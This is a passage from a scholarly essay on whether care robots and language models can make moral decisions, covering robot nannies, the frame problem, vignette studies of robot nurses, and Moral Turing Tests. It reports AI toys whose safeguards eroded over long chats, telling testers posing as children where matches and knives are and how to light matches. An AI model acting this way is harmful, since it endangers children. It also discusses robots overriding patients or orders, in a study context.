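Bryson, in *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*, agreed with much of the paper but thought it exaggerated the threat. Petters, Waters and Schönbrodt (2010), in *Strange carers*, expected children to form their main bonds with human carers even if robots helped part-time. These replies are reassuring about a robot that minds a child for an hour while her parents cook. The Sharkeys had also compared a couple of hours a day with a robot to watching television, provided that people were careful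 about what they let the robot do. None of this addresses the danger in the example of the blocks, because a child with a secure bond to her mother can still fall out of a window within an hour.

Ginevra Castellano and Christopher Peters wrote that a parent would first want the robot to understand where the children are, what they are doing and what they intend to do next, and to relate this to what is happening around them. They considered existing systems far from being able to do this.

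The commentators also disagreed about regulation. Whitby, in *Oversold, unregulated, and unethical*, wanted professional codes to slow the makers down until proper rules were in place. Javier Movellan, who had studied toddlers with a robot in a day-care centre, thought the call for protection overzealous and compared it to the old law that made a man with a red flag walk in front of every car. Bryson predicted that makers would avoid advertising a product as a nanny, because that would expose them to legal claims. They would instead sell something appealing, perhaps with a disclaimer that it was only for entertainment, and leave parents to discover that it kept a child busy. The talking toys on sale fifteen years later fit this description fairly well.

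### Noticing what matters

The machines in the earlier sections mostly had trouble weighing considerations, such as how much harm should count against a refusal. The child with the blocks raises a problem that comes before weighing, because a carer must notice a consideration before she can weigh it. Philosophers call this the problem of moral relevance.

A great many things are true of the room while the child builds. The blocks are red, the fridge is humming, the window is on the fourth floor, its handle has no lock, and she is wearing socks. The window's height and the missing lock matter a great deal, but the colour of the blocks doesn't. Her socks wouldn't normally matter, but they do once she is standing on a pile of smooth plastic. Whether a feature matters depends on the others, so nobody can list the relevant features in advance and have the robot check only those.

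The Andersons' eldercare robot avoided the problem of working out what to notice because its designers had decided that in advance. They gave it ten yes-or-no perceptions, and it could perceive nothing else in the flat. This approach is workable for reminding someone to take medicine, but much less so for looking after a three-year-old.

Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, imagines a robot with a very simple moral rule. It must not knock down a tower of drink cans that belongs to someone other than its operator. When the operator orders it to knock down such a tower, the robot refuses. The operator then turns it to face the tower and tells it to go straight ahead, and it drives into the cans. The rule was sound, but nobody had told the robot that driving forward would break it. A programmer can add that information, but then has to account for a protected tower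 hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower that would fall against the protected one.

This is a version of the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. It began as a technical problem in logic. A statement in a program that moving a cup changes the cup's location doesn't logically imply that the door is still shut and the lights are still on. Somebody has to supply these facts too, and there is no end to them. Misselhorn reports that researchers largely consider the technical problem solved. The wider problem remains that almost any new information might be relevant to what an agent should believe or do.

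The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the wider problem with a story about three robots, which Briggs also retells. The first has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. It pulls out the trolley holding the battery, but the bomb is on the trolley too. The second works out the consequences of every action first, and is still proving that moving the trolley won't change the colour of the walls when the bomb goes off. The third sorts the consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones, and runs out of time setting aside thousands of irrelevant ones. A robot nanny that had to stop a child from climbing somewhere dangerous could fail in any of these ways.

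Horgan and Timmons, in *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009), conclude that general principles without exceptions probably can't capture the whole of morality. They add that people don't need such a complete system to master morality. According to Misselhorn, they allow that principles can capture part of morality, so the frame problem doesn't rule out robots that work from principles.

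A partial set of principles would help a robot nanny. "Keep small children away from open upstairs windows" has exceptions, such as when the house is on fire and a firefighter is at the window, but they are rare. Still, the reply is a better defence of the principles than of the robot. The rule about windows applies to the child with the blocks, but the robot fails because it doesn't recognise that the child could use the pile of blocks to reach the window. Even a complete and flawless set of rules would not solve that problem.

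### What vision and language models have changed

In 2010, a programmer would have had to write a rule connecting blocks with window handles. A present-day model is trained on pictures and text that probably include thousands of descriptions of toddlers climbing. If a parent showed it a photograph of the pile of blocks under the window and asked what was wrong, it would very probably answer that a child could climb the blocks and reach the handle.

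Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this kind of knowledge in *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). They built a large set of undesirable situations from real scenes and hospitals' injury reports. They also had models write behavioural rules for robots and amend them when a case showed they were too crude. With the best of these rules, the models' judgements matched people's in 84.3% of cases, a higher rate than with rules written by people. The Sharkeys could not have pointed to anything close to this, and newer models probably do better.

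But at home nobody asks the robot about the window. From a whole afternoon of ordinary play, it has to pick out the half minute when the blocks become dangerous. Kilov and colleagues' results with facts buried among other details suggest that this is considerably harder than answering a direct question. Storing information that might matter is largely a solved problem for the models, but it is less clear that they reliably detect when that information becomes important.

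### The teddy bear and the matches

In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, published *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, which included tests of toys with built-in chatbots. Companies were selling some of them for children as young as three. Kumma, a teddy bear from the company FoloToy, did worst. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, though its owner could choose another model.

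The testers asked where to find things dangerous to a child. Kumma told them where people usually keep knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. Miko 3, a small robot from another company, told a user whose age was set to five where to find matches and plastic bags. When a tester asked Kumma about lighting matches, it said matches were for grown-ups, then explained in a friendly tone how to light one. Kumma was running on a model from the French company Mistral at the time.

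R. J. Cross, who co-wrote the report, told the news site Futurism that a colleague had asked an online demonstration of FoloToy's chatbot where to find matches, and it recommended dating apps. This might have been a reasonable guess if a lonely adult had asked, and it was absurd only because the person asking a toy was likely to be a child.

In short exchanges, the toys usually deflected unsuitable questions. Their safeguards weakened in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour, about as long as a child might play with one. Once a tester raised a sexual topic, Kumma discussed it in increasing detail and introduced new topics unprompted. PIRG accepted that a young child was unlikely to begin such a conversation. The sexual answers are therefore weaker evidence of everyday danger than the answers about matches, which a child might well ask about.

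OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules on the protection of minors. FoloToy took its products off sale and announced a safety audit, but it was selling the bear again before the end of the month, with safeguards it described as stronger. In December, PIRG reported similar sexual content from a talking rabbit made by Alilo. That month, US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to several toy companies to ask what they were doing to protect children. In January 2026, California state senator Steve Padilla proposed a four-year ban on selling toys with chatbots to minors.

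### What the bear's answers are evidence of

Kumma's early refusals suggest that some moral criterion was at work. Something in the model's training or in FoloToy's instructions made unsuitable answers less likely at first, and stopped doing so later. An instruction to talk as one would to a child may have less and less influence on a language model over an hour-long conversation. On this explanation, Kumma had a criterion, but its effect on the answers was weak.

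The answer about lighting matches fits neither description very well. The bear said that matches are for grown-ups, which is the right consideration, but then explained how to light them anyway. A babysitter who did the same would seem not to have understood what she had said. Under the representation reading, a consideration counts as a criterion only if it affects the choice, and here it seems to have affected only the opening words.

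A tester could check whether a model gives weight to a child's safety by changing only the user's stated age. If users described as forty and four years old both asked how to light a match, a model that gave weight to the child's safety would help only the first. If both got the same steps, with "little friend" added for the child, age would be affecting only the model's tone. PIRG was looking for dangerous products and didn't set out to make this comparison, so its results can't establish how the model reached its answers.

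FoloToy could reply that the bear was badly made, but that would only explain why its criterion was missing or weak. There is a lot of truth in the reply. The company had put a general-purpose model into a soft toy, and OpenAI itself said that ChatGPT was not for children under 13. Most of what the bear said would have been unremarkable in answer to an adult's question.

Human carers have lapses too. Suppose a teenage babysitter, after an hour of pestering, tells a five-year-old that the matches are in the top drawer. In one respect this is worse than what the bear did, because the child now knows which drawer to open. But she will probably realise her mistake a minute later, feel sick, and move the matches. She cared about the child all along and acted against that concern because she was tired. Nothing comparable happened in the bear. Unless someone changed the software, its next long conversation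 could go the same way, and it took a consumer group, a model supplier and a toy company to correct it.

### How much a child's wishes count

Information about matches is harmless to most adults, and withholding it from them would be insulting. The difference is competence, the ability to understand a choice and its consequences well enough to make it for oneself. Sharkey and Sharkey illustrate its importance with a drawer full of sharp kitchen knives. If an old person opens the drawer, a carer should not restrain her. If she has been diagnosed with severe suicidal tendencies, the carer may have a duty to do so. If she has dementia but is well enough to live at home, even a warning may be inappropriate. If a young child opens the drawer, the carer should take the knives and put them out of reach. A robot that recognised only a person and a knife could not tell these cases apart.

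Giving a child's wishes a lower score could cause problems, as the MedEthEx principle shows. Under that principle, a fully autonomous refusal scores +2 and is final. A four-year-old can't make such a refusal, so hers would score at most +1, and the Harm rule would then favour pressing her to change her mind whenever any harm was at stake. Parents do roughly the same when a child refuses an antibiotic.

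The same rule would be badly wrong for a child on a climbing frame. Suppose she wants to climb, and stopping her would prevent some risk of a bruise. Stopping her scores +1 on harm and letting her climb scores −1, a difference of 2, when the rule requires only 1. The rule sets no condition on benefit, so a robot that followed it would stop her every time, however much good the climbing did her. The Andersons never intended the principle for playgrounds, but a designer who reused it there would build the Sharkeys' authoritarian robot, even though the principle comes from respectable medical ethics.

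A child's autonomy differs in kind from an adult's. A competent old woman has a right to decide, even if she decides badly. A small child mostly lacks that right, but she has an interest in learning to decide, which she can do only by making some decisions and getting some wrong. A good carer therefore lets her choose when a mistake would only bruise her, but not when it would kill her. She should also get more choices as she grows, so a robot that was right to keep matches from her at four would be wrong to treat her the same way at fourteen.

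Misselhorn's home care system takes its ranking of values from its user, but a four-year-old can't supply one. Her parents would presumably do it for her, which is reasonable unless her interests conflict with theirs. The Sharkeys describe a child who confides in a robot about abuse. If the robot passes everything she says to her parents, the people she needs protection from may find out before anyone else does. She needs a safeguard that the person who sets up the robot cannot switch off, as does the home help whom Arthur wanted to film.

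The talking toys that PIRG tested decided on moral criteria under the design reading, because somebody had built limits into them. They did so under the behaviour reading only in some short conversations, and nobody has shown that they did so under the representation or understanding reading.

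## Experiments on how people judge a robot nurse

An engineer can examine a care robot's program to find out whether harm or a patient's wishes affected what it did. Coeckelbergh's view that morality relies on appearances suggests looking instead at how people treat the robot. If patients and nurses treat it as something that makes moral decisions, that may be enough for it to count as one. Psychologists have studied people's reactions with vignettes, short written stories that differ in a few details between groups of readers.

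### A robot nurse with orders to use force

In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues used one basic story in four experiments. In 2035, a patient refuses a medicine. The doctor in charge has ordered the nurse to make sure the patient takes it, because the patient might be in danger without it. As far as the nurse knows, the medicine isn't absolutely necessary. The nurse then either medicates the patient by force or disobeys the doctor and leaves the patient alone. Half the participants read about a human nurse and half about an advanced robot.

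Participants rated ten statements from 1 to 7, such as that the nurse's actions were morally right or that they were inhumane. The researchers combined the ratings into one score, where a higher number means more approval. The last column of the table shows how much lower the robot scored than the human when each used force.

| Where | Participants | What else varied | Robot's shortfall for using force |
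|---|---|---|---|
| Library in Espoo, Finland | 135 | Nothing | 0.97 |
| Online | 981 | Whether the nurse was good at the job | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if not |
| Library in Helsinki | 268 | Whether the patient was alive the next day | 0.56 if alive, 0.70 if dead |
| Online | 500 | Whether the doctor was a human or an AI | About 0.7 on average |

The last figure is an estimate. Laakasuo and colleagues report 1.44, but the test result beside it suggests that this is the sum of the shortfalls for the two kinds of doctor.

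In all four experiments, people disapproved more of a robot that used force than of a human who did. When the nurse left the patient alone, they mostly approved of both about equally. The extra disapproval of a forceful robot was modest, accounting for 2% to 6% of the variation in scores that the other factors left unexplained.

Three of the experiments tested whether the gap arises because people think that robots are bad at nursing, that force by a robot is more likely to end badly, or that a human doctor's order excuses a human nurse. The gap remained when the robot was competent, when the patient survived and when the doctor was an AI.

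Competence did affect how people judged the human nurse. They preferred her to obey the doctor if she kept making mistakes, and to disobey if she was good at her job. They preferred the robot to leave the patient alone whether or not it was competent. This is a little surprising, because a robot that keeps making mistakes seems unfit to overrule a doctor. Perhaps people cared more about the robot leaving the patient alone than about whose judgement it followed.

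People preferred that even a competent human nurse leave the patient alone. The University of Helsinki's *Can robots have morals?* therefore overstates the research when it summarises it as showing that people accept human nurses overruling a patient but don't accept robots doing so.

The team also interviewed 30 residents of nine Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, after reading them the version in which the robot uses force. The most common reactions were aversion and fear. Many residents were so concerned about the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot a robot was involved. When the interviewer asked about a human nurse, some residents thought force would be worse from a human, because she would know what she was doing. Many others said they could at least ask her for her reasons, or for some sympathy.

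The first group found the robot less disturbing because they didn't think it could deliberately wrong anyone. So people can dislike what a robot does without regarding it as a moral agent.

### The same refusal without force

In Soares's scenario, Mrs M., a patient with no mental impairment who is being looked after at home, refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. The nurse explains why it matters, then either respects her decision or tells her that she will have to take it, but doesn't use force. Soares also varied whether the nurse was human or robot, and whether the nurse argued from the benefits of the medicine or the harm of going without it.

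The experiment had 524 participants, mostly Brazilian and Portuguese, who each read one of eight versions and gave ratings from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Human or robot | Accepts or rejects the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Moral approval | No clear difference | Accepts 5.16, rejects 4.54 |
| Moral responsibility | Human 4.44, robot 3.30 | No clear difference |
| Warmth | Human 4.28, robot 3.98 | Accepts 4.88, rejects 3.39 |
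| Competence | No clear difference | Accepts 4.83, rejects 5.14 |
| Trustworthiness | No clear difference | Accepts 5.11, rejects 5.37 |

The nurse's decision accounted for about 25% of the otherwise unexplained variation in warmth and 8% in moral approval. Whether the nurse was a human or a robot accounted for about 12% of such variation in responsibility. The effects on competence and trustworthiness were small, at 1% to 2%.

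The wording of the health message affected only how trustworthy the nurse seemed. A nurse who rejected the patient's refusal seemed more trustworthy than one who accepted it if she had talked about the benefits of the medicine (5.54 against 5.01), but not if she had talked about the harm of going without it.

In both the Finnish and Portuguese-language experiments, people generally approved more of a nurse who respected a refusal. The results differ on whether people judge a robot more harshly for overriding one, most likely because only the Finnish robot used force. Laakasuo and colleagues cite earlier work by Vanderelst and Willems, in which people's ratings of a care robot depended partly on whether it repeated a request or gave the medicine by force. But the two stories also differ in other ways, such as the doctor's order and the setting, so the comparison can't prove this.

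A later study by Laakasuo's team also suggests that the patient's wishes matter. According to AlphaGalileo's *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less*, people generally accepted a decision to end a patient's life less from an AI than from a human. The difference disappeared when the patient was awake and had asked to die, since the patient had then already made the main decision.

That study also found that the difference arose at least partly because people considered the AI less competent. This seems at odds with the nursing experiment, where describing the robot as competent did not remove the gap. One explanation is that a sentence about the robot's excellent work didn't change what readers believed robots could do.

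### What an approval rating measures

The participants readily gave moral ratings to a robot, but the experiment may have encouraged them to regard it as a moral agent. The story had already presented the robot as making a decision, and the participants were asked to judge what it did. Laakasuo and colleagues mention a theory that putting a robot in a moral situation may itself make people see its actions as intentional.

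People also give moral ratings to machines that make no moral decisions. Londoño and colleagues showed care workers a video of each kind of robot in their survey and asked them to rate its behaviour on seven scales, including unethical to ethical and unfair to fair. The delivery robot, a trolley that carries medicines and laboratory samples, averaged 6.1 out of 7 in the United States and 6.2 in Mexico and Chile. Presumably few care workers thought it had acted on a principle. They probably meant that they saw nothing wrong with using it.

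Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people prefer robots which can disobey orders for the sake of abstract moral principles. The ratings could also reflect a simpler wish that robots not force medicine on people who have refused it. Similarly, a passenger wants a lift's doors to reopen when somebody is standing between them, even if another passenger is holding down the close button, but she doesn't think the lift is defying an order on principle. A flat ban on force would give most of these participants what they wanted, but a robot with such a ban would decide on moral criteria only under the design reading.

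Judging a decision is also different from accepting whoever made it. Laakasuo and colleagues compare the robot to a child who has to make a decision that no child should face. People can think the child decided well or badly and still think an adult should have decided. The researchers describe nursing robots as essentially "moral zombies", which make morally relevant decisions without being true moral agents.

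### Who gets the blame

Responsibility is probably a better measure of whether people see a robot as a moral agent, because holding someone responsible means more than disliking what happened. Readers of Soares's story held the robot much less responsible than the human nurse. The University of Helsinki reports a similar result when the patient in the Finnish story died. About two thirds of the care-home residents blamed the doctor or the programmer for the forced medication. Many weren't sure who should ultimately be responsible, but they were adamant that it wasn't the robot.

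Londoño and colleagues recruited 152 participants in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. After each video, participants could answer open questions about why they accepted or rejected the robot and what ethical issues it raised. Two researchers independently sorted a fifth of the answers into themes and compared their results, then one of them sorted the rest.

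One participant imagined a robot taking the wrong drugs to the wrong room and asked, "Who takes the blame?" Another wondered whether the nurse, the hospital or the manufacturer would be at fault for an injury during a transfer. A third added the therapist in charge and the programmer, and wanted the question of blame settled before anyone used the robot. Participants in the United States raised accountability more often than those in Mexico and Chile, who wrote more about adapting robots to local conditions and about relationships in care.

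None of the answers Londoño and colleagues quote on this theme proposes blaming the robot. But they don't report how many people raised the question, and the robots in the videos had no moral choices to make. People might answer differently about a robot that argued with a patient about her medicine.

A Robohub poll described Jack, who has had a stroke and orders his care robot to bring him junk food, although his doctor has advised a healthy diet. Among 325 responses to this case and a similar one about an alcoholic, attitudes depended significantly on who owned the robot. Respondents to an online poll may not be typical, but the result suggests that many of them saw the robot partly as property, to be used as its owner wished.

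Whom people blame matters in practice. If a hospital replaces a nurse with a robot, patients no longer have the nurse to hold responsible, and the blame has to move to a doctor or programmer who may never have met them. That is tolerable if everyone knows in advance who will answer for the robot's actions. If people came to think the robot made the decisions, its owners could more easily blame it when something went wrong.

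Nurse researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argue that health care organisations cannot replace nurses' moral agency with AI. They say AI "lacks sentience, intentionality and accountability" (AONL, *AI must not replace nurses’ moral agency, nurse researchers say*). Accountability differs from the other two because people can partly confer it. The law makes companies accountable although they feel nothing, and it could in principle do something similar for robots, but it could not make them sentient.

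### The Moral Turing Test

Readers of the vignettes know which nurse is the robot. In an older kind of test, the judges aren't told which participant is the machine. Alan Turing proposed such a test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge converses in writing with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (Allen, Varner and Zinser, 2000) adapts this into a Moral Turing Test by restricting the conversation to morality. The machine passes if judges can't identify it more often than chance.

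Allen and colleagues saw that this version depends heavily on the ability to talk about morality, whereas many people act well without being able to explain why. They therefore considered giving the judge descriptions of what a person and a machine had done, with clues to their identity removed. But a machine could then fail by behaving too well. If one carer never loses patience in a year of night shifts, for example, the judge will guess that this carer is the machine.

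In the comparative Moral Turing Test, the judge decides whether the machine or the person is less moral, and the machine passes if judges don't choose it more often than the person. A machine carer with endless patience would pass this version. But the standard may be too low, because people often behave badly. A machine could also win most of the comparisons and still occasionally do something terrible that hardly any nurse would do.

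The Andersons' Ethical Turing Test of GenEth measured how far the program's verdicts agreed with those of ethicists, without requiring anyone to identify the machine. Aharoni and colleagues (2024) came closer to the original proposal in *Attributions Toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test*. They showed 299 American adults pairs of written moral evaluations, one by a person and one by GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The participants first rated the answers without knowing that a machine had written any of them, and they rated GPT-4's higher on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness.

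The researchers then told participants that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked them which one. Participants identified it more often than chance. GPT-4 therefore passed something like the comparative test but failed the original one. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that it may have failed because its answers seemed better than the human ones, though differences in style could also have helped participants identify it.

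GPT-4 is now an old model, and the people it was compared with were not professional ethicists. *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) compared advice from a later model, GPT-4o, with advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

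These results are strong evidence that language models can write moral advice that people respect. Like the benchmarks of models' moral reasoning, they concern written answers. The judges didn't bear the consequences of the advice or learn how it turned out.

In *The Moral Turing Test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024) asked 230 people whether they agreed with moral judgements and whether they thought a machine had written them. People tended to prefer the language models' judgements, but were less likely to agree with a judgement if they believed it came from a machine.

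### From being treated as an agent to being one

Someone who thinks that being treated as a moral agent is enough to be one can build on Coeckelbergh's point about appearances. A new nurse's colleagues treat her as a moral agent because she answers questions, takes criticism and behaves as they expect. The philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) that holding people responsible is bound up with attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and needs no further theoretical justification. On a view like this, a robot that people treat as a moral agent would be one, just as a banknote that every shop accepts is money.

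If this view is right, the experiments count against today's robots, because people don't treat them as fully responsible. Laakasuo and colleagues cite a theory that responsibility is a kind of conversation, in which people ask for reasons, give reasons and respond to complaints. The care-home residents complained that they couldn't negotiate with the robot in the story. A robot run by a language model could at least hold such a conversation, so people's attitudes might change.

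Money is a poor model for moral agency. Banknotes are money because people accept them as money, so people can't all be wrong about whether they are. But people have been wrong about who is a moral agent. Slave owners often treated the people they enslaved as property whose moral judgement wasn't worth consulting, though those people were moral agents. If being treated as a moral agent made someone one, the slave owners would not have been mistaken.

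People also attribute motives to things that have none. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. Almost all of the students described the shapes as living beings, usually people, with motives such as anger or fear. In Soares's experiment, participants who had imagined a more humanlike robot tended to approve slightly more of what it did (a correlation of 0.14) and to consider it more competent (0.23), though a robot's face does not affect how it weighs harm against a patient's wishes.

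Moral Turing Tests raise a further problem for the view that being treated as a moral agent is enough to be one. If people stop respecting moral advice when they learn that a machine wrote it, their treatment of the author changes although the author has not. On this view, GPT-4 would have been a moral agent during the first half of Aharoni's experiment and might have stopped being one when the researchers revealed that a computer had written some of the answers. A defender could reply that only informed and settled treatment counts. But informed people would want to know how the machine reaches its answers, so their treatment would depend on facts that the view was supposed to make unnecessary.

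Identical answers can also have different causes. The philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible stage of a conversation of limited length and looks up the next one. Nobody could build it, because the list would be far too long, but it would pass a Moral Turing Test without weighing any moral considerations.

Participants gave the robot in Soares's story an average of 5.07 for moral approval when it respected Mrs M.'s decision. The story doesn't explain how the robot decided, so that rating would fit either a robot that had weighed her refusal or one that played a recorded sentence.

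## What genuine moral reasoning would require, tested on the cases

People's approval of a robot nurse doesn't show whether it reasons morally, because they can approve of it without knowing whether it weighed any moral considerations. Philosophers have proposed stricter requirements: the machine must act for moral reasons, understand those reasons, and be able to question its own standards and answer for what it did.

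The best-known argument about moral reasons comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser offer two objections to such weapons that are meant to hold however much the engineering improves. The first is that nobody can put moral judgment into a program. The second is that a machine would lack the right reasons even if it always made the right decision. Both objections would also apply to a care robot that helps decide whether somebody gets a drug she can't live without.

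### Whether morality can be put into rules

John Danaher, a legal philosopher, sets out the objection about programs in *Should we stop killer robots* (2015). With "machine" in place of "autonomous weapon", it goes like this:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
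3. Therefore, a machine cannot exercise moral judgment.

Purves and colleagues treat the premise about machines as fairly obvious, because programmers give machines step-by-step instructions, and spend most of their effort on the premise about morality. John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that however subtle a moral code is, there will be cases in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. For example, if a designer forbids a robot to hide pills in food, the robot will eventually care for a man who has asked for his pills in yoghurt, and refusing him would seem wrong.

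Jonathan Dancy goes further and defends particularism, the view that moral judgment doesn't depend on general principles, because a feature that counts in favour of one action may be irrelevant to another, or even count against it. If a man has borrowed a book from a friend, he normally has a reason to return it to him. If he learns that the friend stole it from a library, Dancy thinks this reason disappears rather than being outweighed. Similarly, a patient's enjoyment usually counts in favour of what she is doing, but not if she is enjoying humiliating her home help. If Dancy is right, machines that score duties have a deeper problem than a missing duty or two, because the Andersons' programs and Pontier and Hoorn's reasoner all assume that a benefit always counts in favour of an action.

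Generalists, who think that morality does rest on principles, can reply that Dancy has described the reason too loosely. The reason to return a borrowed book is that it belongs to the lender, and this book never belonged to the friend. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued more generally in 2000 that right actions must share a pattern, even if nobody can state it briefly. Children learn to use "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply the words to new cases, which they could hardly do if right actions had nothing in common. McDowell would answer that only someone who already shares a moral outlook can see the pattern. Ross's view lies between the two sides, since his duties always count in the same direction but no rule determines which is stronger. Many generalists, including Brad Hooker, accept that people need judgment to apply principles.

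The argument is flawed whoever wins this dispute, because "codifiable" can mean two things. If it means that people could write the principles down, McDowell may well be right that morality isn't codifiable, but a machine doesn't need it to be. Danaher points out that with machine learning, a programmer supplies only rules for generalising from examples, and the machine infers its own principles. For example, the language model would ask the old woman when her dizziness began, even though nobody wrote a principle about dizziness for it.

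If "codifiable" means instead that some computation could make moral judgments, a machine does need morality to be codifiable. But the particularists' examples show only that lists of principles fail, not that a network with billions of weights must fail too. Purves and colleagues add that uncodifiable judgment may need consciousness, practical wisdom or a wide-ranging adjustment of principles and intuitions to each other, and they think computers are capable of none of these. They may be right, but then their case rests on those claims and not on whether morality fits into rules.

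Passamonti (2024) argues in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* that machines that infer moral principles from cases cannot reproduce human-like moral reasoning because of the halting problem. This is the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve it for every program and every input. But his proof rules out only a method that works in every case. MedEthEx still settled all 18 of its case profiles, and a robot that is undecided after ten seconds can call a nurse. Nurses also face the same limit unless human thought can do something that no computation can, which the proof doesn't establish.

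A more modest and more plausible worry is that machines may lack moral sensitivity, the skill of recognising which features of a situation matter and how. In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, Graff (2024) notes that critics often leave it unclear whether they deny machines full moral agency or even functional morality. He examines the second denial by asking whether machines can have moral sensitivity. He thinks fixed rules are too rigid for this, and that a machine that learns from examples may generalise from them in ways no human would, because it doesn't share a human way of life. This is a doubt about reliability, and Graff leaves room for machines in restricted domains. Reminding people to take their medicine might be one of these, except when someone has an unusual reason for refusing.

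### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues' other objection grants that a machine might one day decide as well as a person. It can be put in four steps:

1. There is a moral objection to letting an agent make life-and-death decisions if it cannot act for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason takes a mental state, either a belief joined to a desire or the attitude of taking something to be a reason.
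3. Machines have no such states.
4. So there is a moral objection to letting machines make life-and-death decisions, however good the decisions are.

To support the opening claim, they imagine a sociopathic soldier who kills only legitimate targets but doesn't care about the moral reasons for sparing everyone else. Most people would object to an army that deliberately recruited such men. His counterpart in care might be a nurse who respects refusals only because complaints would cost him his bonus. He would treat the old woman just as well as a kinder nurse would, but her family would probably ask for someone else.

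Purves and colleagues allow that the objection could be outweighed if machines made many fewer mistakes. Danaher asks us to compare two options: a soldier who exercises sound moral judgment but picks a wrong target 20% of the time, and a weapon that has no moral reasons but picks a wrong target only 5% of the time. It is hard to insist on using the soldier, particularly if one imagines being near the target. The objection also covers only decisions about life and death, so it would not apply to a robot that decides when to mention a vitamin, but it might apply to one that decides whether to report a refused heart drug.

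The comparison with the sociopath is weaker than it looks. The family worries about the nurse partly because he has motives of his own, which could lead him to neglect the patient once the bonus scheme ends. EthEl has no competing motives. Someone could change its program, but then the family should worry about that person. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also argues that the objection is unsound.

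The claim that machines have no beliefs or desires can also be challenged. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, imagines philosophers helping to build a robot that is a moral agent but has no experiences. She argues that the idea of acting for a reason doesn't rule out such a robot. In one example, Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, though holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. Similarly, a teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without any feeling of wanting it. On several leading theories, a state counts as a belief because of what it represents or what it causes.

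This wouldn't make every scoring machine a moral agent, because Semler also requires moral concepts, which she thinks plausibly have to be flexible. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute. EthEl's "harm" fails this test because it occurs only as a number attached to a missed dose. EthEl can't represent a fall or its own email as harmful. A language model can combine the word "harm" with almost anything, though using a word flexibly may not amount to having the concept.

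Constantine Sandis distinguishes what explains an action from the agent's reason for it. Oversleeping can explain why someone missed a lecture without being his reason for missing it, though it could be his reason for seeing a doctor if he keeps oversleeping. In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, Sandis (2021) asks whether robots can act in the light of considerations that they take to favour what they do. The doctor's figure for harm explains why EthEl sent its email. A defender will say that the figure is also EthEl's reason, because under its principle more harm counts in favour of emailing. Purves and colleagues would call the figure only a cause. The two sides could agree about every line of the program and still disagree about whether the figure is EthEl's reason, because they mean different things by "taking something as a reason".

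The newest contributions divide in the same way. *Against Coercion* (2026) holds that a weak responsiveness to reasons is enough for both humans and machines, and that current language models arguably show some. It also asks why a system that can respond to its users' reasons could not respond to its own. But John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who developed the idea of reasons-responsiveness, considered the weak version insufficient for moral responsibility, because an agent could satisfy it by responding to one bizarre reason and ignoring all the others. They required an intelligible pattern of responses to reasons, and a care robot should meet at least that standard.

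Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that reasons guide a language model's outputs at all. He argues that the model isn't committed to what it produces, and that picking words at random doesn't amount to choice. He is right about randomness, since adding it to a machine wouldn't make the machine the author of its outputs. But someone who thinks reasons do guide the outputs needn't appeal to randomness. If a robot asks about dizziness in nearly every run when the patient has mentioned it, and hardly ever when she hasn't, randomness explains very little of its behavior. The point about commitments is harder to answer. A nurse who promises on Monday not to phone the doctor and phones on Tuesday has broken her word. A robot that does the same may have no record of what it said on Monday. An engineer could give it one, but Keshet would say that having the record doesn't mean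 the robot made a promise.

### Understanding the reasons and questioning the standards

In a later paper, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker and two of the critics, Purves and Jenkins, argue that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other human beings, because artificial agents cannot understand the value of human life. Similarly, a patient may let a nurse question her about a refusal because the nurse knows what it is to be ill and frightened, without meaning to give a machine the same permission. That is a good reason to ask her before the robot arrives whether it may question her, though many people would rather explain an embarrassing side effect to a machine than to a person.

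Whether a machine could understand the value of her life depends on what understanding is. If it requires having felt something, Véliz's argument from sentience applies and no present machine qualifies. Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) describes moral understanding as a set of abilities. A person who understands why an action is wrong can follow an explanation of it, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusion when the reasons change. Someone who has only learned from a trustworthy friend that the action is wrong may be unable to do any of this.

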